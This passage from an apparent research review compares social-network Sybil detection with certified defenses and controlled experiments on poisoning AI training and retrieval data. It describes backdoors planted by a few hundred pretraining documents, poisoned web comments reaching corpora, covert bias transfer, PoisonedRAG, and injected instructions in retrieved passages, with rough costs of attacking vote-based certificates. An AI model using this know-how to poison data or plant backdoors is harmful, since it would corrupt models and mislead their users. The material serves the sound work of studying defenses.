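The rule would have made a large difference on Renren, where the largest group had 73 attack edges for every link between Sybils. At Renren's acceptance rate of 26%, the group's members would have needed nearly two such links for every attack edge.

The table suggests that such a rule may be too weak to push attackers back into the isolated clusters that graph defenses can find. Even at an acceptance rate of 10%, a group of Sybils can have a conductance of 0.06, while the Facebook network contains honest groups with a conductance of 0.02, so a defense that looks for the most isolated group would still pick an honest one.

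### Adding behavior to the graph

Several later systems check both behavior and links, so that an attacker who evades one check should fail the other. Íntegro, which Boshmaf and colleagues tested alongside SybilRank at Tuenti, first predicts which honest users are likely to accept requests from Sybils, using features such as their number of friends. It gives these users' links a low weight and then spreads trust from seeds much as SybilRank does. Little trust should reach the Sybils, because attack edges mostly lead to victims.

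VoteTrust treats accepting a friend request as a vote for the sender and rejecting it as a vote against them. It gives more weight to votes from people reached by trust spreading from the seeds, which keeps Sybils from voting each other up without limit. VoteTrust ideally needs every friend request in the network's history, but according to *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020), social networks don't usually have such old data ready for analysis.

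*SybilFrame* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2015) uses two classifiers. One estimates how likely each account is to be honest, and the other how likely two linked accounts are to be of the same kind. Loopy belief propagation then combines these estimates. In each round, every account sends its neighbors a message about what they are likely to be, based on its own estimate and the messages it has received. A link between two accounts that seem different in kind carries little influence. After five or six rounds, the program ranks accounts by the result.

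Gao and colleagues tested SybilFrame on a Twitter network of 21.3 million accounts. They labeled as Sybils the 145,156 accounts that Twitter had suspended. The Sybils averaged 127 attack edges each, and about half had no links to other Sybils, so the network resembled Renren's. The table compares SybilFrame with its own account classifier, used without the graph. The stricter settings put more weight on avoiding false alarms.

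| Method | Honest accounts flagged | Sybils missed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9.4% | 31.8% |
| SybilFrame | 8.0% | 33.5% |
| Classifier alone, stricter | 8.5% | 41.6% |
| SybilFrame, stricter | 4.2% | 48.9% |

Most of the accuracy comes from the classifier. The graph stage makes little difference with the first settings, and with the stricter ones it halves the false alarms but misses more Sybils. SybilBelief, an earlier method that passes messages in a similar way but has no such classifiers, labeled nearly every account a Sybil.

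Gao and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.4% for the stricter version, but a program that called every account honest would be right more than 99% of the time, because so few accounts were suspended. At the stricter settings, SybilFrame would flag roughly 800,000 active accounts along with 74,000 suspended ones. Some of the active accounts were probably Sybils that Twitter had missed. Of the 100 accounts that SybilFrame ranked as most suspicious, 29 were still active, and Gao and colleagues judged 24 of these to be fake. But undetected Sybils should be most common at the top of the ranking, so this is weak evidence about the other 800,000. SybilFrame is more useful for deciding which accounts to inspect first, because 552 of its 1,000 most suspicious accounts were suspended, about 35 times as many as SybilRank found.

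Gao and colleagues also argue that attackers who imitate honest behavior would have to link their Sybils to each other, which would make the graph stage more effective. This argument uses the same reasoning as the acceptance-rate calculation, and they did not test it on Twitter.

### Attacks on the combined systems

In *Thank You For Being A Friend* (2017), Koll, Schwarzmaier and colleagues simulated attacks on all three systems. Based on the Facebook bot experiment, they assumed that a stranger's request succeeds with probability 0.2, rising to 0.7 as the two accounts gain friends in common. In their targeted attack, a Sybil sends requests at random until somebody accepts, then approaches that person's friends and the friends of each person who accepts after that. An attacker can also use some accounts to find people who accept strangers, then approach those people's friends with new accounts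 that have no rejections on record.

Koll and colleagues varied the number of requests per Sybil up to 100 on a Facebook network of 4,039 users. When Sybils sent requests at random, VoteTrust worked well across the whole range. SybilFrame performed perfectly up to 40 requests per Sybil if the Sybils were tightly linked to each other, but its performance fell quickly beyond that. Once enough messages from honest users had crossed the attack edges, the Sybils' links to one another spread the false belief that they were all honest.

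None of the systems reliably detected the targeted attack when Sybils linked mainly to honest users. VoteTrust did best, with a detection score above 0.8, but catching every Sybil would have meant flagging about 30% of honest users. When Koll and colleagues lowered the range of acceptance rates to between 0.1 and 0.5, that share fell to about 10%. The targeted attack works against VoteTrust because it removes the unusually high rejection rates that VoteTrust uses to identify Sybils.

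Íntegro has a flaw that doesn't depend on targeting. Suppose a Sybil has ten attack edges and Íntegro reduces the weight of each to a tenth. The Sybil then receives about a tenth as much trust. But Íntegro ranks each account by its trust divided by the total weight of its links, and that total has also fallen to a tenth, so the Sybil's rank hardly changes. The lower weights help against a large group of Sybils that share a few attack edges, but not against Sybils that each have many.

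These were simulations with planted attackers. Koll and colleagues did not have the data to train the classifiers that Íntegro and SybilFrame use, so they simulated the classifiers by applying the published error rates. For SybilFrame, the link classifier missed 80% of attack edges. When they assumed a classifier that missed only 30%, SybilFrame could separate Sybils from honest users even under the targeted attack, and with one that missed 10% it was close to perfect. SybilFrame's result therefore depends on how well a classifier can recognize attack edges. On Twitter, Gao and colleagues detected only 18% of them.

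### Facebook's approach to new accounts

By 2020 Facebook had reliable labels, real or fake, for most of its active users, while the early designers had only a handful of seeds. Breuer and colleagues used these labels to build SybilEdge, which looks for fake accounts within days of their creation.

SybilEdge doesn't assume that attack edges are scarce. It assumes that fake and real users choose different people to befriend, and that some of those people respond differently to the two. From past requests, it estimates how often each established user hears from fake and from real accounts, and how often that user accepts each kind. For every friend request by a new account, it then updates the odds that the account is fake:

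new odds = old odds × (rate at which fakes choose this person ÷ rate at which real users do) × (probability of this response to a fake ÷ probability of this response to a real user).

Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, so the odds that a new account is fake start at 1 to 19. The account sends a request to someone who rejects 80% of requests from fakes and 40% of requests from real users. Fakes are also twice as likely as real users to send this person a request. If the person rejects the request, the odds double once for the request and again for the rejection, which raises the probability that the account is fake from 5% to 17%. After three such rejections, it is 77%.

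This makes it harder for fakes to exploit people who accept everyone. These people are as likely to accept a fake as a real user, so their acceptance doesn't change the odds that the sender is fake. If many fakes seek them out, sending them a request becomes evidence that the sender is fake.

Breuer and colleagues trained SybilEdge on three months of Facebook data and tested it on accounts that joined in the following week. Its detection score was 0.91 for accounts that had sent more than 15 requests. In a separate comparison in one country with about a million users, SybilBelief, the best older method, scored at most 0.77 and did no better than guessing on the accounts that had sent the most requests. The share of rejected requests, which had separated Sybils from normal users well on Renren, generally scored below 0.7 on Facebook.

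Facebook's own classifiers supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the score doesn't measure how well SybilEdge handles fakes that those classifiers miss. Breuer and colleagues also ran the test on past data, so the attackers had no chance to react. An attacker who knew the method could send requests to the people real users tend to choose. SybilEdge can ignore the choice of targets and use only their responses, which removes this weakness but lowers the score to 0.80.

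PreAttacK, a 2023 successor, instead relies on whom a new account sends requests to and doesn't need their responses. *Sybil Detection using Graph Neural Networks* reports that PreAttacK scores about 0.9 before anyone has accepted a request.

### Learning the pattern of links

Graph neural networks again use the links between accounts, but learn from examples how to interpret them. SybilGAT, presented in *Sybil Detection using Graph Neural Networks*, starts from a small set of accounts with known labels. For each account, every layer of the network combines information from the account's neighbors, and the program learns how much weight to give each neighbor. SybilGAT can therefore learn to discount some links, whereas SybilRank treats all of an account's friends alike.

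SybilGAT uses no profiles or posts, partly because generative AI can now produce convincing ones. Like older graph defenses, it assumes that the pattern of links reveals Sybils, but it learns that pattern from data rather than fixing it in advance. It therefore also assumes that a pattern learned on one part of a network, or on an artificial network, holds elsewhere.

On a Twitter network of 269,640 accounts with known Sybils, SybilGAT scored 0.85, compared with 0.80 for SybilSCAR, an earlier method that passes estimates between neighbors. The other tests used planted Sybils. On a Facebook network with 20 random attack edges per Sybil, a two-layer version of SybilGAT scored 0.75 and SybilSCAR scored 0.63. An eight-layer version scored 0.45, worse than guessing, although eight layers worked best on some artificial networks. A defender would therefore need labeled data from the network being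 defended to choose the number of layers.

The tests included attackers who aimed some of their links at the known honest accounts, but not attackers who study the trained model and arrange their links to evade it. *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (2025) makes an assumption closer to SybilEdge's, that some users resist requests from Sybils and that a defender can identify those users.

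## Formal guarantees against poisoned AI data

Researchers have proved theorems about poisoned AI data that resemble those for social networks. Many provide a certificate, a proof that a model's output cannot change while the number of poisoned items stays below a stated limit, though defenses differ in what they count as an item.

| Defense | What it counts | Assumed limit | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
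| Filter by origin | Groups of data that make the model worse | Poison comes from few origins, and the labels are genuine | No proof, but the filter removes harmful groups |
| Partition and vote | Parts of the training data that an attacker changes | Fewer than half the gap between the top two answers | The answer stays the same |
| Learn from many sources | Corrupt sources | A fixed fraction, below one half | The error has an upper limit |
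| Answer from each passage separately | Poisoned passages among those retrieved | A small minority, often one in ten | The answer's quality has a lower limit |

### Dropping groups that make the model worse

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a defense that groups training data by origin, such as the device or account that supplied it. The defense trains the model with and without each group's data, compares the results on trusted examples, and drops the group if the model does better without it. A second version works without trusted examples.

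Testing whole groups makes sense because a single poisoned item rarely has a measurable effect. But the method works only if attackers can't forge the origin labels and the poison is concentrated in a few groups. If an attacker spreads 1,000 poisoned items over 1,000 accounts, dropping any one account changes almost nothing. The comparison can also miss poison that affects only one rare question, since the test examples may not include that question.

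Filtering data by origin is still uncommon for language models. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with literature up to May 2026, lists data provenance as a direction for future research.

### Partition and vote

A developer can also limit the effect of poison without trying to find it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by training many models on separate parts of the data:

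1. A numerical hash of each training item's content assigns the item to one of *k* partitions. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by *k* and use the remainder.
2. The developer trains one model on each partition.
3. The models vote on every new input, and the most popular answer wins.

An item's partition depends only on its own content, so adding or removing one item changes one partition and at most one vote. The proof pessimistically assumes that a single poisoned item gives the attacker full control of that vote.

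Suppose there are 900 partitions, and 600 models label a picture "cat" while 300 label it "dog". Every vote that the attacker switches from "cat" to "dog" narrows the gap by two. After 149 switches "cat" still wins by 451 to 449, and after 150 there is a tie. The answer is therefore certain to survive 149 changed partitions. In general, it survives *r* changes if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2*r* + 1.

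Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong to a different partition.

The certificate is useful even if the training data already contains poison. If 100 of the items behind this vote were poisoned, removing them could not have changed the answer, so the clean data would also have produced "cat", although that answer could still be wrong.

No certificate can exceed about half the number of partitions, even when the vote is unanimous. Using more partitions raises this ceiling but leaves each model with less data to learn from. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed items. The figure was only nine on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs for training, and 20 on German traffic signs. Up to half of the test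 images have smaller certificates than these, and an attacker who can choose the target would choose one with a narrow vote.

The guarantee is stronger against an attacker who can change only labels, because each model can then learn from all the images without their labels and use only the labels in its own partition. This raised the figures to more than 600 changed labels on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10.

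Later variants let the partitions overlap. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each item in several models according to a fixed plan, which improves the certificates. Bagging instead trains each model on a random sample, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that such defenses also cover backdoors, in which a hidden trigger in the input changes the model's behavior, provided the trigger works only if the training data was poisoned.

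### From labels to generated text

A classifier picks one of a few labels, but a language model writes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and each token affects the ones after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token in turn. They distinguish stability, which guarantees that the attacker cannot change any of the output, from validity, which guarantees that the attacker cannot bring about a particular harmful output. Changing the first word of an answer about cleaning from "You" to "To" would violate stability but harm nobody, while advice to mix bleach with ammonia is something validity should rule out.

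An attacker usually needs more poison to break validity. Suppose 500 models choose a software tool for an AI agent, with 300 votes for tool A, 150 for tool B and 50 for tool C, which would send money to the attacker. The attacker can create a tie between A and B by switching 75 votes from A to B, but has to switch 126 votes from A to C to make C win, 176 to 174.

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 partitions and fine-tuned a small language model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The maximum possible was 250, so the models must have been almost unanimous. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150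 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, although running them in parallel would remove most of the delay.

This certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so poison in the pretraining data could affect every vote. In controlled experiments, about 250 poisoned pretraining documents have been enough to plant a simple backdoor.

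The guarantees were much weaker for longer text. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences between pairs of answers into 20 partitions, which limits any certificate for a single answer to nine changes to the data. They could guarantee that about the first six tokens of an answer would stay the same with one change, but less than one token on average with nine. The guarantee against a specific harmful text covered 20 to 25 tokens with one change and eight or nine tokens with nine changes.

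Voting worked far better in practice than the certificates guaranteed. Ghitu and Wicker also ran an existing attack that manipulated 10% of the preference data, far more than any of the certificates covered. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 49% of the time against a single model and 6% of the time against the 20 models voting together. An attack designed to defeat the vote might do better.

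### When a fraction of the sources is corrupt

Levine and Feizi's hash ignores where an item came from. Other theorems count corrupt sources instead. Qiao and Valiant (2018), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, consider a program that estimates how often each value of some quantity occurs. Many sources supply *k* samples each, and a fraction *ε* of the sources may supply anything at all. If the honest sources all draw from the same distribution, the program can reduce its error to the order of

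*ε* ÷ √*k*,

and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With 10% corrupt sources and 100 samples from each source, the error is on the order of 0.1 ÷ 10, or 0.01. With one sample from each source it is on the order of 0.1.

Larger batches help because honest sources look more alike when each contributes many samples. A corrupt source that deviates too much stands out, so it can push the estimate only a little. But differences between honest sources also add to the error. This is a serious problem for web text, since a chess forum and a medical journal have little in common. A defense that treats unusual sources as corrupt could repeat the mistake of the graph defenses that classified isolated honest communities as Sybils.

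*Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) weights each source by how closely its data matches a small set of trusted data, which serves as a trusted seed. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) shows why it helps to keep track of sources. If an attacker can corrupt a fixed fraction of the items in one pooled dataset, no amount of additional data lets a learner approach the best possible accuracy. If the attacker can instead corrupt a fixed fraction of the sources, below one half, a learner can approach that accuracy by collecting more data from each source.

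These results seem to favor requiring every source to supply a lot of data. Such a rule makes fake sources easier to detect but not much harder to create, because a language model can write thousands of plausible documents for each one.

### Answering from each passage separately

If a system retrieves ten passages, a single poisoned one is a tenth of the evidence. If the model reads them all together, an instruction in that passage can also make it ignore the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers.

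For a multiple-choice question, RobustRAG takes a majority vote across the retrieved passages. If an attacker can insert one passage into the top ten, pushing out the lowest-ranked one, the certificate uses the nine passages that are sure to remain. If the leading answer is ahead by more than one vote among these nine, the inserted passage can't change the result. The lead needs to exceed only the number of poisoned passages, rather than twice that number, because each poisoned passage adds a vote but doesn't switch an existing one.

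Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to write a final answer from those keywords alone. With the default settings and ten usable answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two of them. An attacker with one passage can get a word over this threshold only if an honest answer already contains it. To calculate the certificate, a program tries every set of keywords the attacker could produce and records the worst final answer.

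Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with passages from Google Search, assuming one poisoned passage in ten. On multiple-choice questions, they guaranteed a correct answer for 69% to 71% of questions, depending on the language model. On questions with short free-text answers, they guaranteed 26% to 38%. In actual attacks, the attacker got the desired wrong answer at most 15% of the time, compared with more than 90% in some tests without the defense.

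The guarantee disappears when five of the ten passages are poisoned. Xiang and colleagues expect few poisoned passages in web search, because they regard the search engine as trusted and think an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. But an attacker may need fewer than five. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) found that, on three sets of questions, an average of 19% to 31% of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer word for word. That is two or three in ten, so about three poisoned passages could match or outnumber them. This count leaves out passages that express the answer in other words, so the true margin is probably somewhat wider.

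*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids calling the language model once for each passage by converting the passages to embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then forms every subset of a given size, finds the subset closest to the majority of the others, and averages that subset's embeddings. The method needs more than half of the subsets to be free of poison. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two passages are poisoned, but only 21, less than half, are clean if three are poisoned.

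With 20% of the passages poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time on one set of questions, and the system answered 71% correctly. But the theorem limits only how far the combined embedding can move, and a small movement could still change the answer. Tan and colleagues justify the limit on poisoned passages by arguing that exceeding it would be too expensive for the attacker.

### Giving higher-ranked passages more weight

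Shen and colleagues treat a higher search rank as a sign that a passage is more reliable. Their system generates a separate answer from each passage, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then keeps the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If several groups are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked passages.

If the contradiction detector never made a mistake, this method would exclude all poisoned passages whenever they were a minority. For an imperfect detector, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of letting one in shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, if at most a fifth are poisoned and the detector is very accurate. With 20 passages, 16 of them honest, the proof requires that the detector wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers no more than about 3% of the time.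 In simulations where this error rate was 5%, the method still excluded nearly all poison until about seven of the 20 passages were poisoned.

The proof also assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but an attacker who finds wording that gets past the detector can use it in every poisoned passage. Shen and colleagues tried this with a poisoned passage containing an instruction to answer "A or B", where A is correct and B is the attacker's answer. When the poisoned passage was ranked first, the system kept it for 72% of questions instead of 61%. Accuracy did not fall, because the final model usually chose A.

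For longer lists of results, the system draws many small random samples and favors passages near the top. In the tests, it drew 20 samples of two passages each from 50 results, and each result had 90% of the weight of the one above it. The top result therefore had about 10% of the total weight and the last about 0.06%. The most favorable version of the theorem requires that, on average, more than half of the samples be free of poison. An attacker could therefore control the bottom 38 results without breaking the guarantee, but controlling the top four would break it.

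The experiments showed the same pattern. With one language model, the attack succeeded about 22% of the time when the poisoned passage ranked first and about 1% when it ranked last. RobustRAG, which ignores rank, did better when the poisoned passage ranked first.

Researchers disagree about whether this trust in rank is justified. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate their results. Xiang and colleagues ignored rank because attackers can manipulate it. The two papers have three authors in common. A defense that uses rank depends partly on the search engine's resistance to manipulation, which neither paper measures.

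### Estimating reliability from agreement

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) estimates how reliable each source is by comparing it with the others, rather than relying on rank. The program collects every source's answers to a set of factual questions, takes a majority vote on each question, and measures how often each source agrees with the winning answer. Sources that agree more often get more weight in the next vote, and the program repeats this until the weights settle. To answer a user's question, it takes a weighted vote among a few of the most reliable sources that have relevant information.

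The program's estimates can be quite accurate. Using Google News to check a politician's claims, it estimated that 17.5% were true, while fact-checkers had found 16.5% to be true. For an account that posted breaking news, it estimated 66%, and the true figure was 74%.

Hwang and colleagues do not prove a certificate. Agreement among sources is also a poor test of reliability if one attacker runs several of them. Suppose three honest sources always give the correct answer, and five Sybil sources always give the same false one. The Sybils win the first vote on every question, so the program rates them as perfectly reliable and the honest sources as completely unreliable. It calculates each source's weight as the number of sources times that source's estimated reliability, minus one. Each Sybil gets a weight of 7 and each honest source gets −1, so the honest sources' votes count against the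 correct answer.

A patient attacker could also have fake sources answer the test questions truthfully and lie about something else later. Hwang and colleagues mention the related risk that someone could hack a reliable account and use it to spread false information before the program updates its estimates.

### An attacker who can open more sources

A developer could also combine source labels with the partition method by hashing each document's web domain instead of the document itself. All the pages from one domain would then go into the same partition. The certificate remains valid because any change to one domain's pages affects only one model.

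Return to the vote of 600 to 300, which survives 149 changed partitions, and suppose an attacker publishes 1,000 poisoned pages.

| What the hash uses | Where the attacker publishes | Partitions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Each page's content | One domain | About 600 |
| The domain name | One domain | 1 |
| The domain name | 260 domains | About 225 |

Hashing by domain works very well against an attacker with a single site. If an attacker registers 260 domains with random names, they land in about 225 partitions. Roughly 150 of these would have voted for the winning answer, so if the poison switches all of those votes, the result is about a tie. The domains cost $2,600 at $10 each. An attacker who could predict both the hash and the votes would need only about 150 domains. Hwang and colleagues allow a source to be a single social media account, which can cost far less than a domain.

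The multi-source theorems have the same weakness. If an attacker controls 10 of 100 sources, the corrupt fraction is 10%. If the attacker then opens another 90, it rises to 100 of 190, which is more than half. The developer could try to count owners instead of domains, but would then need to work out which domains have the same owner. This is Douceur's problem of distinguishing entities from identities.

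Hashing by domain has a drawback even without an attack. All of Wikipedia would go to one of the 900 models, and the other 899 would train without it. Levine and Feizi prefer partitions of roughly equal size, which are hard to achieve when sources differ so much in size.

A defender of certificates can reply that the theorem still holds. The certificate covers up to 149 changed partitions but does not limit how many an attacker can change, just as SybilLimit's theorem takes the number of attack edges as given. This explicit scope makes the certificate easier to evaluate than a filter known only to have stopped all the attacks its designers tried.

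Certificates can also be useful where sources are hard to create. Suppose 30 hospitals each train a model on their own records, and the models vote 24 to 6 for a diagnosis. An attacker would have to corrupt at least nine hospitals to change the result, and cannot add new ones if the existing members decide who joins. On the open web, a developer could use the certificate to estimate the price of an attack. Changing the result of the 600 to 300 vote with 260 randomly placed sources costs $2,600 if each source costs $10, but $2.6 million if the developer accepts only sources that cost $10,000 to establish.

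## Controlled poisoning experiments on training and retrieval

Certificates guarantee an answer only while the amount of poisoned data stays below a limit. Researchers find out how much an attack needs by planting poisoned data themselves and then training or querying the system, much as others planted Sybils in social networks.

### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers studying the poisoning of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, had earlier assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model.

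Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger models got proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. They also tried some variations in the amount of data and ran each setup three times, training 72 models in total.

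The poison was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

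The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The backdoor also appeared after the models had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

Two other tests showed the same pattern. In one, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, so that the model would comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

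Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also leave open whether more complex behavior needs more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues put the poison directly into the training data, so it never passed through a crawler or filter that could have rejected it.

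### From a web page to the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a poisoned comment on somebody else's web page would reach a training corpus. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and detected comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in saved copies. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality. The overall chance is

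0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible with automated commenting. Most of these attempts would fail only because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped those pages would need about 6,300 comments on pages that the crawler later collects, or more if moderators delete some.

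The filters removed most pages, but not because of the poison. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%.

However, the poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. Neither experiment tested whether 250 such short texts are enough. Graf and colleagues set the amount of poisoned text as a percentage of all training tokens, with a minimum of 0.001%. For their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, that minimum is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 37.5-word comments.

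The poison in those tests favored one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, and it shifted the models' preferences. Graf and colleagues then trained the models to follow instructions, which removed more of the effect from the larger ones. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a test, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison, the type Souly and colleagues used, but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. The figure of 250 documents may therefore not apply to a developer who rewrites the whole corpus.

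### Poison that filters catch and poison they miss

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, poisoned a dataset so that its owner could detect whether somebody had trained a model on it. The model learned to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

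This poison was easy to remove because it consisted of unreadable strings of words and word fragments. An ordinary quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality, and Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that a perplexity filter would also work. They didn't try to disguise the poison, so the result doesn't show that such filters would stop an attacker who did.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made poisoned training data that looks like ordinary, concise answers. They told a language model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while it answered thousands of everyday prompts. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still became biased toward the target.

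Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defenses that filter or alter the data. In one, a language model was told the target and how the attack worked, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers for removal. The same informed judge had caught every poisoned example in several other attacks, so the filters were not simply weak. In another defense, a language model rewrote every answer. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models named the target when asked for their favorite religion, leader and so on. For the baseline, the researchers removed a random tenth of the data.

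| Model and target | Baseline | Informed judge | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

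Rewriting cut the rate by more than half in four of the eight cases, though it stopped none of the attacks completely. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates them. Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

The attack needed far more poison than the others. In the main tests, every example was poisoned. In a smaller test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the percentage of poisoned examples mattered, not the number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. This may be because their trigger appeared only in poisoned documents, so clean text taught the model nothing about it. A general preference has no trigger, and clean answers to similar prompts may weaken it.

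The two experiments therefore don't show that an attacker can poison a model with little data and also avoid detection. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate measures, efficiency and stealth, and notes that some researchers have used "stealthiness" for both. The attack in *Winter Soldier* needed little data, but its poison was conspicuous. *Phantom Transfer* used inconspicuous poison that made up much or all of the data. The comments that Graf and colleagues tested come closest to being both efficient and stealthy, but the filters they passed were designed to remove low-quality text rather than poison.

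When content filters fail, a developer depends more on knowing where the data came from. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of the dataset and the trained model. Provenance could be quite effective against their attack, because whoever supplies most of a fine-tuning dataset is probably a single contractor or publisher the developer can identify. It would help less against comments scattered over thousands of unrelated websites.

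### A fixed count and a fixed fraction

SybilLimit could accept about ten Sybils per attack edge because the systems it protected tolerated a certain fraction of Sybils. If a filter for a training corpus also admitted ten poisoned documents per attack edge, and 250 documents were enough for a backdoor, an attacker would need only 25 attack edges. This calculation is only illustrative, because the ten comes from simulations of SybilLimit and the 250 from a gibberish backdoor, and a real corpus filter could admit far more or far fewer documents per attack edge.

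The table compares this with an attack that must poison 0.1% of all documents.

| Documents in the corpus | Attack edges needed for 0.1% | Attack edges needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | 25 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 25 |

A larger corpus is safer if the attack must poison a certain fraction of the documents, but not if it needs only a certain number. In that case, a larger corpus may even be easier to attack, because it draws on more sources. Suppose one source in 100,000 lets the attacker in, and each such source contributes ten poisoned documents. A corpus with a million sources has ten attack edges and 100 poisoned documents, which was too few for the attack to work in the experiment. A corpus with ten million sources has 100 attack edges and 1,000 poisoned documents.

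Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers worked on the study by Souly and colleagues, argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page they control into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed. It says an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. If so, limiting the number of documents per source would give little protection unless their length were also limited, and the first attack edge would matter much more than the next 24.

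The fixed count also applies only to some kinds of harm. *Phantom Transfer* depended on a percentage, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) treats general quality loss on clean text as a function of the share of poisoned tokens. A defense that keeps this share small could prevent broad damage but still admit enough poisoned documents to create a backdoor.

### Five passages among millions

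In retrieval, an attacker may need even fewer documents. Zou and colleagues presented the best-known attack, PoisonedRAG, at a security conference in 2025. It adds five passages for each question it targets. Each passage must rank high enough for the retriever to select it and must cause the language model to give a false answer. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Later attacks have needed only one passage.

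One of the collections used to test PoisonedRAG has 2.7 million passages, so five poisoned passages are about 0.0002% of it. If the system retrieves five passages per question, the attacker can supply all five. Their small share of the corpus is no protection, because the retriever selects exactly the kind of text that the attacker has written. If each attack edge let the attacker add ten documents, one edge would be more than enough to supply the five.

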